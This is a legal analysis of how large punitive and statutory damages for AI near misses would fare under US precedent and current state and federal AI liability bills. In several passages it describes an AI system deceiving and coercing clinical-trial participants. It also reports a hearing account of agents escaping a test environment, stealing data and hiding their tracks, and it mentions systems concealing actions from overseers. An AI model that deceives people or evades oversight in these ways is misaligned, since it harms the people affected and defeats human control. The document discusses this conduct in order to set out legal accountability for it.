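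A March 2025 ruling about a drink called Joint Juice shows how a judge might reduce an award. Premier Nutrition had sold 166,249 units in New York with misleading claims about joint health. The jury put customers' losses at just under $1.5 million, and the customers asked for $500 per unit, or $83 million, under a state false-advertising law. Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed $50 per unit, the amount in a related New York statute, in his *Order Awarding Statutory Damages of $8.3 Million on Remand*. One reason was that New York bars class actions in its own courts from seeking these minimum sums, which suggested that its legislators had not wanted such large totals.

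Seeborg had reached the same $8.3 million in 2022 by drawing on punitive damages cases. The Ninth Circuit told him to use the 1919 test instead, and he arrived at the same figure. It is about 5.6 times the customers' loss, a single-digit ratio. At least for very large awards, the choice of test may matter less than the appeals courts suggest. Tushnet (2025) remarks in *court once again reduces false advertising statutory damages award to 10%* that this kind of challenge "never works in copyright."

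The results look like this, valuing each shared song at $2:

| Case | Proven or estimated loss | Statutory sum | Multiple of loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas railroad (1919) | $0.66 | $75 | 114 | Upheld |
| *Thomas-Rasset* (2012) | $48 | $222,000 | About 4,600 | Upheld |
| *Tenenbaum* (2013) | $60 | $675,000 | About 11,000 | Upheld |
| Joint Juice (2025) | $1.5 million | $83 million | 56 | Cut to $8.3 million |
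| *Wakefield* (2022) | Not quantified | $925 million | Unknown | Sent back to the trial judge |
| *Golan v. FreeEats* (2019) | Not quantified | $1.6 billion | Unknown | Cut to $32 million |

The total award, rather than its multiple of the loss, predicts whether courts will uphold it. Courts upheld awards thousands of times the loss when the defendant owed less than $1 million, but balked at a multiple of 56 when the defendant owed $83 million. The Eighth Circuit, which later decided *Golan*, said in *Thomas-Rasset* that the total matters as well as the amount per violation. These decisions would make a $2 billion award harder to defend.

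Congress, however, never chose $925 million as the penalty for 1.85 million robocalls. It set damages of $500 per call, and the total depended on how many calls were made. A legislature that set $3.2 billion for releasing a system in the most dangerous tier would have chosen the total itself, so a judge who cut it would be overruling a much clearer legislative decision.

### When does an award become a fine?

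The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines." In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), a national waste company tried to drive a small Vermont competitor out of business. A jury found that the competitor had lost $51,146 and awarded it $6 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause does not limit punitive damages when the government neither brought the case nor receives any of the money.

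The Court did not decide whether punitive damages count as a fine when a state takes a share of them. A developer that lost a product case in Georgia could argue that at least the state's 75% is a fine. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated a payment as a fine if it serves even partly as punishment. The state could answer that a private plaintiff brought the case, and that the developer owes the same amount whoever receives it. The Ninth Circuit rejected an excessive-fines challenge to Oregon's share, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

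In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that states must obey the Excessive Fines Clause. Tyson Timbs had pleaded guilty to selling a small amount of heroin, and Indiana tried to take his $42,000 Land Rover, worth more than four times the maximum fine for the crime. After the ruling, Indiana's courts eventually let Timbs keep the car.

Even so, classifying the state's share as a fine might not reduce it much. A fine is unconstitutional only if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense, and courts give weight to the penalties the legislature authorized. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a Florida clinic submitted 214 false Medicare claims that cost the government $755.54. The minimum penalties came to $1.177 million, about 1,560 times the loss. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the award as a fine but upheld it.

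Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, has challenged a judgment much larger than the clinic's over its promotion of two HIV drugs. A jury found it responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims, and in 2025 a judge ordered it to pay $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The penalties are more than ten times the government's $120 million loss. Janssen (2025) argues that the penalties violate both the Excessive Fines and Due Process Clauses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supports the company and argues that the Excessive Fines Clause applies even when whistleblowers bring the case.

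The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, scheduled argument for March 18, 2026. Its decision should be a better guide to billion-dollar AI awards than the piracy cases. The Supreme Court's latest excessive-fines decision is less useful. *Pung v. Isabella County*, decided in June 2026, concerned a Michigan county that sold a family's home over a $2,241.93 tax debt. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Pung v. Isabella County, Michigan* (2026), the Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause did not entitle the family to more than the surplus from the sale.

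A legislature could avoid the Excessive Fines Clause by letting the plaintiffs keep the whole award. It would have to defend the windfall politically, but the 1919 decision suggests the windfall would not be a constitutional problem.

### Could an award of 200 times the loss survive?

The best precedent for Weil among the punitive damages cases is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993). An oil company made a bogus claim to a competitor's drilling rights to pay lower royalties. The competitor spent $19,000 on legal fees defending those rights, and a jury awarded it $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award, which was 526 times the loss. The lead opinion considered the millions of dollars the scheme might have cost the competitor if it had worked. It borrowed an example from a West Virginia case in which someone fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks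 only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award far more than a small multiple of $10 to punish that person.

The gunman's shot is almost exactly what Weil means by a near miss. If a court counted potential harm in the clinical trial, it would compare the $2 billion punitive award with $2.01 billion of harm ($10 million actual and $2 billion expected), a ratio slightly below one to one.

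But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that the potential harm in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. The 100 participants are a tiny fraction of the people a catastrophe would affect. If the $2 billion expected cost fell evenly on about 340 million Americans, the participants' total share would be roughly $600, which leaves the ratio at about 200 to one. *TXO* also involved a deliberate scheme against a particular victim, whereas nobody at the AI developer intended a catastrophe.

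The Court lets jurors treat danger to other people as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. It also said in *State Farm* that a defendant should pay for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, not for unrelated misconduct. The clinical trial satisfies that requirement fairly well, because deploying a deceptive system both injured the participants and created the larger risk. Weil's formula helps by giving smaller awards for injuries less related to the catastrophe. The main problem remains that nearly all of the $2 billion is for danger to people outside the lawsuit.

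The 1919 decision lets a legislature charge for that danger, while the 2007 decision bars a jury from punishing a defendant directly for harm to others. A statute's prospects therefore depend on its design:

- **Weil's formula** would probably fail at anything like 200 times the loss. The award would still be a jury's punitive damages, so a court would probably apply the *Gore* guideposts. At nine times compensation, the participants would receive $90 million, or 4.5% of the target. The legislature could improve the odds by authorizing a civil penalty of similar size, since courts compare punitive awards with civil penalties.
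- **A fixed multiplier of 201** has a better chance, because the legislature would have chosen the ratio and announced it in advance. But it would apply equally to a billing chatbot that could never cause a catastrophe, and a court could easily find $2.01 billion wholly disproportionate in that case.
- **A fixed sum for each unsafe release** is the strongest option. It gives clear notice, reflects a legislative judgment about the public danger and does not depend on the plaintiffs' losses.

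Any of these would be harder to defend if imposed without fault. The Arkansas railroad could have avoided the penalty by charging the legal fare. If a developer owes $3.2 billion even after taking every known precaution, the only sure way to avoid the penalty was not to release the system. A court might accept that for an extremely dangerous system, but it would be more likely to uphold the penalty if the developer could have reduced it by adopting specific safeguards.

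Courts can also reduce fixed sums. Seeborg kept 10% of what the Joint Juice customers requested, and the courts in *Golan* kept 2%. At those rates, a $3.2 billion award would fall to $320 million or $64 million. A developer that expected such a cut would plan around the smaller amount, even if the statute remained in force.

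## What would a state AI statute have to say, and what do the bills say?

Courts are most likely to uphold very large damages if a legislature has clearly authorized them. None of the 2024 to 2026 state and model bills discussed here would authorize damages scaled to a catastrophe that did not happen. Several would help injured people get compensation from AI developers, and some allow ordinary punitive damages, mainly for deepfakes and harmful chatbots.

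### Seven provisions

To adopt Weil's proposal, a state would need a statute with seven provisions. If legislators left one out, existing law would fill the gap, usually in the developer's favor:

| Provision | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A claim that covers small injuries and people who never used the system | Plaintiffs have to rely on negligence, product liability or another existing claim |
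| Punitive damages without malice or recklessness | The state's usual fault requirement applies, even if the developer is strictly liable for compensation |
| Permission to charge for harm that did not happen | Jurors may treat the wider danger as evidence of how bad the conduct was, but may not charge for it |
| An express exemption from the general cap, the standard of proof and similar limits | The general limits apply |
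| A method for setting the amount | Jurors choose a figure, and judges review it fairly strictly |
| A rule on who gets the money | The plaintiffs keep it, except where a split-recovery statute gives the state a share |
| An effective date, and the event it refers to | Courts usually apply a new law only to later conduct, and the parties argue over whether that means the release or the injury |

Strict liability normally covers only compensation, but legislators could easily assume it covers punitive damages too and overlook the second provision. In North Carolina, for example, one ground for punitive damages is "willful or wanton conduct," which the General Assembly's *Chapter 1D* (1995) defines as conscious disregard of other people's safety that the defendant knows or should know is "reasonably likely" to cause harm. A developer could be strictly liable for the clinical trial and still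 owe no punitive damages there, because a catastrophe with a 0.2% chance is not reasonably likely and nobody at the company knew about the deception.

The third provision cannot override the federal rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. But a statement that the award reflects the danger to the public would help plaintiffs rely on the Supreme Court's 1919 railroad decision.

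### Lifting the general limits

In North Carolina, for example, a bill that authorized punitive damages without mentioning the state's limits on them would leave those limits in place. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Scope of the Chapter* (1995), the limits apply to "every claim for punitive damages," whether it comes from a statute or the common law, and "prevail over any other law to the contrary." A later legislature can make an exception, but judges would expect to see it in the text. The safest method would be to amend the scope section itself.

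Giving the award another name might not exempt it from a state's limits on punitive damages. North Carolina defines punitive damages by their purpose, so a court could treat a "catastrophic risk charge" as punitive damages if its purpose was to punish and deter. But in *Andrews*, Indiana's Supreme Court exempted a statute's triple damages from the state's general limits. An award that a bill simply calls "punitive damages" would be harder to exempt, and Missouri's courts have applied the general cap to punitive damages under a consumer protection statute.

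The New Jersey Legislature's *Determination of award; limitations; exceptions* caps punitive damages "in any action" unless the claim is on a list of exceptions. The American Tort Reform Association says the exceptions are bias crimes, discrimination, disclosure of AIDS tests, sexual abuse and injuries caused by drunk drivers. The legislature could exempt AI near misses from the cap by adding one line to this list.

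That line would not be enough in every state, because a cap is often only one of several limits. Georgia would still allow only one punitive award per defendant in product cases, and Florida would still restrict repeated awards for the same conduct. Texas would still require a unanimous jury, and Colorado would still require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An AI statute should therefore cite the section number of each limit it displaces.

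### Rhode Island's strict liability bill

Rhode Island's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), comes fairly close to Weil's ideas about compensation. It would make developers pay for an injury, however careful they were, if an AI system did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

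In the clinical trial, a person who tricked and coerced people into taking a dangerous drug would have committed an intentional tort, so the developer would probably owe the $10 million in compensation. But the developer might owe nothing under the bill if the deception resulted from the drug company's negligent supervision.

H 8052 does not mention punitive damages. Rhode Island has no general cap, so the main obstacle would be proving malice or recklessness. The bill's presumption about mental states might not remove this obstacle, because it concerns the AI system's state of mind. Where a tort depends on the wrongdoer's state of mind, the court presumes that the AI system had the required state of mind if a person who acted similarly would have had it. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, but it cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

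This presumption probably would not establish the developer's malice, because it concerns the AI system's state of mind and applies to the elements of a tort, whereas malice is a condition for a particular remedy. The plaintiffs' best argument would be that the system is like an employee whose malice counts against the employer. But states such as California generally make a company pay punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if a senior person was involved, and nobody at the developer approved the deception.

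Legislators could add a sentence that attributes the AI system's state of mind to its developer for punitive damages. The state could then keep its malice requirement and still allow punitive damages against a developer whose system deceived people. But the sentence would not cover a system that did harm through carelessness, and it would allow punitive damages for a lying chatbot that could never cause a catastrophe. The bill would still need a way to measure the larger risk.

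An earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covered only very large models and injuries to people who were not using them. Weil called that version "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in the General Assembly's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), although the bill did not mention punitive damages either.

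The 2026 version drops both restrictions but gives developers stronger defenses. Under the 2025 bill, a developer could defeat strict liability by showing that its system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Under H 8052, the same showing would defeat all liability, including common-law liability. A developer that recklessly released a dangerous system could therefore avoid ordinary punitive damages if the system had behaved as well as a careful human in the incident that led to the lawsuit. The defenses also refer to a "covered model," a term the 2026 bill does not define.

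Neither version has advanced far. A House committee held the first for further study in February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and BillTrack50 reports that the second, H 8052, was also held for further study on March 26, 2026.

### A bill for catastrophes that have already happened

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill called the ARCH Act. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, defines this as any of the following:

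- 100 or more deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The clinical trial would not qualify because it injured only 100 people, and most other near misses would also be too small. Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models can be counted together over 12 months, so a long run of small accidents might qualify. Even then, the bill does not provide for punitive damages, so the victims would have to rely on the state's existing rules.

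The infrastructure category is more promising because it has no minimum number. If an AI system cut off a city's power for an hour, a court might call that a significant disruption even if only a few people were hurt.

Someone with an injury below the bill's thresholds might also benefit indirectly. The bill declares that developing and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law, and it preserves common-law claims. She could argue that the developer is therefore strictly liable to her under common law. The developer would reply that legislators would not have set such high thresholds if they had wanted strict liability for every injury. Both arguments are plausible, so a state that adopted the bill should specify whether strict liability applies to injuries below the thresholds.

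Legislators could turn the ARCH Act into a near-miss statute by removing the requirement that a catastrophe has happened and adding a sum for each capability tier. They could keep the requirement that limits the Act to models capable of causing catastrophic harm, because it already makes plaintiffs prove something close to what the tiers would require.

### A product liability bill with uneven results

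The institute's other model bill has no minimum amount of harm, so it would cover the clinical trial. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The plaintiffs would otherwise rely mostly on the state's existing product law.

This bill does not mention punitive damages either, but it would change the maximum award in some states. Classifying AI models as products would remove the caps in Georgia and Nevada, but would not raise the limit in Connecticut or Louisiana. Where no cap applied, plaintiffs would still have to prove the usual level of fault.

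The bill would require developers to keep records of their safety tests and incident reports for at least six years, and courts would consider whether developers had documented any decision to release a model despite known risks. If the records were missing, a judge could assume they would have hurt the developer's case on whether the model was defective. Developers would therefore gain less by avoiding written records, although the bill would not ensure that warnings reached senior managers.

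The bill would take effect 90 days after enactment and apply to any later harm, even if the developer had released the model years before. That makes sense for compensation, but it is riskier for punitive damages, because a developer could object that the state was punishing it for a decision made before the law existed. A better rule for punitive damages might cover new releases immediately and older systems only if the developer still offered them after a grace period, which would give developers time to test or withdraw them.

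### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's A5607 is also a product liability bill, but mainly concerns privacy and harm to chatbot users. An Assembly committee approved it 5–1, with one abstention, on October 19, 2026. Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that it was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

According to the official statement reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), the bill would require chatbot providers to ensure that their products do not injure users. A user harmed by a violation of certain provisions could recover actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The statement does not list punitive damages. To collect $2 billion at $5,000 per violation, the trial participants would have to prove 400,000 violations.

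The participants might count as users if the system had recruited them by chatting with them. Someone injured when an AI agent disabled a power station probably would not. If the participants proved enough fault to win punitive damages under New Jersey's general law, the law's cap would limit those damages to $50 million, because its list of exceptions does not include A5607 claims.

The bill is based on a model by three advocacy groups, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). The model does allow punitive damages for "reckless and knowing violations" of its sections on privacy and on disclosure to users, but not under the section that makes providers strictly liable for injuries. A company that knowingly sold users' chat logs could therefore owe punitive damages under the model, while a company whose chatbot encouraged a suicide could owe them only under other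 law. The model does not set an amount for punitive damages or override any cap on them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, introduced in February 2026 as HB 5044, uses very similar language about strict liability for injuries to users.

### Bills that allow punitive or multiple damages

Many narrower bills do let people recover more than compensation. Most of the examples below come from Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026). The New York State Senate published the text of S 9051, the New Jersey Legislature published S3668, and LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A2710* (2026) summarizes A2710.

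| Bill | Subject | Damages beyond compensation |
|---|---|---|
| New York S 6278 | Intimate deepfakes | Punitive |
| Virginia HB 697 (2024) | Defamatory synthetic media | Punitive |
| Michigan SB 760 | Chatbots that can harm minors | Punitive |
| New York S 9051 | Injuries from advanced chatbots | Punitive |
| New Jersey A2710 | AI that simulates romantic relationships | Punitive |
| New York A9396 | Prices based on personal data | Triple damages, and at least $5,000 per violation |
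| North Carolina HB 970 | Software that helps landlords fix rents | Punitive or triple |
| New Jersey S3668 | Failing to tell consumers they are talking to an AI | Triple, under the consumer fraud act |

The multipliers apply to losses that plaintiffs have actually suffered. None is larger than three, and none is meant for catastrophic risk.

The deepfake bills are a poor model for Weil's purposes because the wrongdoer is usually a person who meant to cause harm. New York's S 6278, for example, covers people who spread images to harass, annoy or alarm someone, though it also covers websites that host the images. Legislators could support punitive damages in such cases without accepting that a company should pay them when nobody intended harm.

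Michigan's SB 760 is more encouraging for Weil because it would create a remedy that plaintiffs there ordinarily lack. In Virginia, authorizing punitive damages without mentioning the cap would leave the $350,000 limit in place. North Carolina's bill would allow punitive damages, subject to the limits in the state's general law.

S 9051 and its Assembly counterpart also make causation easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages self-harm and the user then self-harms, the court presumes that the chatbot caused or contributed to the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. An AI catastrophe statute could use a similar presumption. For example, if an AI system hid its actions from its overseers, a court could presume that this failure was relevant to a larger danger unless the developer showed otherwise.

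ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported on October 28 that New York was enacting new restrictions on chatbots. Even a law with S 9051's punitive damages clause would provide only ordinary punitive damages, because that clause contains no reference to unrealized risk.

### A shield for developers in Illinois

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for some of the worst accidents. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. Cutinello, reporting on a hearing, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative.

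The bill defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The clinical trial could fall within this definition. It seriously injured exactly 100 people, and deceiving and coercing volunteers would probably be a crime. If the developer had met the publication requirements and had not been reckless, the participants could lose even their compensation. The shield would not apply if the trial had injured 99 people. The trial therefore injured enough people for the developer to escape liability under SB 3444, but too few for the ARCH Act, which requires 500 injuries.

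The bill would do little to reduce existing punitive damages, because most states already require recklessness or worse. But it would conflict with any later statute that imposed them without fault. A developer might argue that damages scaled to a possible catastrophe are liability for a critical harm, and so fall within the shield even after a near miss that did little harm. That argument would be weak, because the definition refers to harm that a model has caused, but legislators should still rule it out expressly.

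The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

### What California's vetoed bill allowed

The best-known earlier attempt was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have let the state's attorney general seek punitive damages under California's general punitive damages statute, which requires proof of malice, fraud or oppression. The bill would have preserved injured people's existing claims but given them no new right to punitive damages.

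SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for a violation that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety," even if nobody had been hurt. But the maximum penalty would have depended on how much the developer spent on computing power to train the model. Two models that took the same spending to train would have carried the same maximum, even if one was far more likely to cause a catastrophe.

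## Can Congress set the rules, and would current bills do so?

Congress could authorize catastrophe-scaled damages nationwide, so that a developer could not escape them by moving to a state with a low cap. None of the federal AI bills and drafts of 2025 and 2026 appears to do this. Several would make compensation easier to win, and most would leave state punitive damages law unchanged. But one House draft might void a state law that multiplied damages for AI developers, while still allowing ordinary lawsuits against them.

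### Where the power comes from

Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it. The relevant subject here is commerce among the states, which the US Supreme Court reads broadly enough to cover almost any economic activity that affects the national market. That clearly includes selling access to an AI model in every state.

*United States v. Morrison* (2000) shows a limit on Congress's power to regulate commerce. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, accused two football players of raping her and sued under a 1994 federal law that let victims of gender-motivated violence claim compensatory and punitive damages. The Court struck down that part of the law because such violence is not economic activity. A developer that had used a system only internally might cite *Morrison*, but the argument would be weak because building advanced AI is plainly a business.

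A federal law could also let a jury count the risk to people in every state. In *BMW v. Gore*, the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW for lawful sales in other states, but said Congress had "ample authority to enact such a policy for the entire Nation." Under state law, a New York jury might be able to count only the 6% of the risk that falls on New Yorkers. Congress would still have to respect due process, so a fixed sum would remain safer than a jury's estimate.

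State judges must apply valid federal law even when it conflicts with their own state's law. In *Testa v. Katt* (1947), a car buyer in Rhode Island paid $210 more than federal price controls allowed, and federal law let buyers sue for up to three times the overcharge. Rhode Island's highest court refused to enforce the claim, which it saw as another government's penalty, and the US Supreme Court reversed. If Congress created a claim for multiplied damages, the participants in Weil's clinical trial could bring it in a Virginia court, and the judge could not apply Virginia's $350,000 cap.

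Congress may not order a state legislature to pass or repeal a law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court explained that federal law can override state law only by giving rights to private parties or imposing duties on them. Congress could therefore make a developer owe a certain sum regardless of Virginia's cap. It could also offer states money to repeal their caps, much as it used highway funds to raise the drinking age.

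### A new claim, or an exception to state caps

The more thorough approach would be to create a federal claim with its own punitive damages. Congress would decide what plaintiffs have to prove, how to set the amount and who gets the money. Choice of law would also matter much less, because all 100 participants would have the same rights under the claim wherever they sued.

Congress could instead leave the claim to state law and provide that state caps do not apply to injuries caused by advanced AI. The Superfund law on hazardous waste similarly overrides some state filing deadlines. People exposed to a toxic chemical may not discover the cause of their illness for years, and in some states the deadline could pass before they did. Since 1986, federal law has prevented the filing period in these state-law suits from starting before the plaintiff knew, or should have known, that the substance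 caused the harm. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld this provision in *Freier v. Westinghouse* (2002).

The Superfund provision is the best precedent for lifting state caps, because Congress changed a single rule of state tort law in plaintiffs' favor. But the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014). An electronics company had sold contaminated land in North Carolina in 1987, and residents who learned of the contamination in 2009 sued in 2011. The state's statute of repose barred suits brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act. The Court held that Congress had changed only ordinary filing deadlines, not statutes of repose, so the residents lost.

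A federal law that lifted "caps on punitive damages" could fail in the same way, by leaving in force the states' other limits, such as the recklessness requirement and the restrictions on repeated awards. It would also have no effect in Michigan and Nebraska, where punitive damages aren't available.

States could also deliberately defeat the exception, which they could not do to a federal claim. A legislature that disliked uncapped awards could abolish punitive damages in AI cases, and Congress could not order it to restore them.

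### Congress has usually restricted punitive damages

When Congress has intervened in state tort law, it has mostly done so to protect defendants. In 1996 it passed a product liability bill that would have required clear and convincing evidence of "conscious, flagrant indifference" to safety. The bill would usually have limited punitive damages to the greater of $250,000 or twice compensatory damages, with a lower limit for small businesses. In the clinical trial, the maximum would have been about $20 million, even in California.

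President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill, objecting that it intruded on state authority and generally displaced state law only where that law was better for consumers. The House failed to override the veto.

Congress had more success with narrower laws:

- **The Y2K Act (1999)** covered suits over computers that could not handle dates after 1999. It required clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages and capped awards against small businesses at the lesser of $250,000 and three times compensation. It did not cover personal injuries.
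- **The SAFETY Act (2002)** protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology when an attack leads to a lawsuit. It bars punitive damages and any "other damages not intended to compensate a plaintiff for actual losses." Renaming the award a risk charge would not avoid that wording.
- **The Price-Anderson Act (1957)** limits nuclear operators' total liability and guarantees a pool of money for victims. In 1988, Congress amended it to bar punitive damages against anyone whose liability the federal government has to cover.

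Price-Anderson is the closest of these to Weil's subject, because it deals with an industry whose worst accident could cost more than any company can pay. Its ban on punitive damages makes sense where the government pays the damages, since taxpayers would otherwise pay the punitive award. That reason does not apply to AI developers today, because the government does not insure them, but it would apply if Congress adopted Trout's indemnity plan.

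Congress has authorized punitive damages for some federal claims. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows them for willful violations, without a dollar limit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows them against employers that discriminate with malice or reckless indifference, but caps the total of punitive damages and most compensation at $300,000 per plaintiff, even for the largest employers. Both laws require fault, and neither was written to make defendants pay for a disaster that did not happen.

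### Karen Silkwood's plutonium

If Congress regulates AI safety without addressing damages, state punitive awards may well survive. The leading case is *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, was contaminated with plutonium in November 1974 and died in a car crash soon afterwards. Her father sued the company over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, about 20 times as much.

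The year before, the Supreme Court had held that only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear plants. Kerr-McGee argued that a state jury was regulating safety when it punished the company. The dissenting justices agreed, and a $10 million penalty almost certainly does affect how a company runs its plant.

The Court nevertheless ruled five to four that federal law did not block the award. It found that Congress had expected people to keep their state remedies and accepted the tension between those remedies and federal control. The company could also obey federal rules and pay state damages. An appeals court later set aside the award and ordered a new trial for other reasons, and Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million.

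*Silkwood* supports the view that states could keep punishing AI developers after Congress creates a federal safety regulator. But the ruling rested on what Congress had intended, so Congress can change the result, as it partly did for nuclear accidents four years later.

### New federal claims against developers

Congress has considered several ways of making AI developers pay for harm. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Relying on existing law would leave the state caps on punitive damages and the recklessness requirement in place.

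The *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Developers would be liable for carelessness, and also for a defect that made a system unreasonably dangerous, even if they had been careful. The bill's definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors," which would help the clinical-trial participants argue that the system's deception was a defect.

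The bill does not mention punitive damages. Plaintiffs could seek "damages, restitution, or other compensation," and the phrase "other compensation" suggests that all three terms refer to compensation. A plaintiff could argue that "damages" normally includes punitive damages, but that argument would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the plaintiff would still have to show serious fault, and the court would have no formula for measuring the risk.

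The bill would leave much more room for state punitive damages. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it allows stronger state protections that fit its principles of "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency." Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, describes this as a floor that states could build on. A state law charging developers for uninsurable risk should qualify. But state caps would also survive, because a limit on a state claim does not conflict with a federal claim for compensation.

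Two other provisions could matter if Congress later added punitive damages:

- The bill forbids contract terms that waive rights or rule out "any forum or procedure." This would probably let users sue in court despite an arbitration clause, which a state could not achieve by itself.
- It would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. That would be risky for punitive damages. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court said that imposing them retroactively "would raise a serious constitutional question."

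Senator Marsha Blackburn released a similar liability plan on March 18, 2026, as part of a much larger draft, the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) reports that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. It lists fines and statutory damages for particular violations, but no punitive damages for dangerous releases. The law firm said on March 20 that Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft, although Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) describes it as introduced.

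Blackburn's draft has a savings clause for any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." This clearly covers an ordinary negligence suit and the punitive damages that go with it, but it might not cover a state multiplier that applied only to AI. The multiplier would probably survive anyway, because the draft's preemption provisions mostly override state law only where it conflicts with federal law, and a developer could obey federal law while paying more under state law.

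### Rogue agents and the October drafts

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, used it to promote an AI Agent Accountability Act. Accounts conflict on whether the bill had been introduced. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called the legislation "upcoming," while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

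The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The hacking law currently lets private victims obtain only compensation and court orders. Unless the bill changes that, it would not authorize punitive damages, let alone awards scaled to a catastrophe. One incident raised at the hearing involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment, tried to steal data and hidden their tracks. Without such a change, if cleaning up after a similar escape cost the victim $5 million, the developer would owe about that much under the bill, even if the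 same failure could have let the agents shut down a hospital network. Victims could still seek punitive damages under state law, because the bill seems to add to existing liability without replacing any.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that goes further on compensation, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would have to pay for harm their agents caused even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Weil, now at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

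If Trahan's draft covers AI agents used in drug trials, it would close that gap for the clinical-trial participants, who might then collect their $10 million without proving negligence. Strict liability alone would not add the $2 billion. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the aim as making it easier for third parties to sue. Weil shares that goal, but it is only half of his plan. The effect on state law would depend on whether Congress let people bring state claims alongside the new federal one.

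### How a ban on AI laws could void a state multiplier

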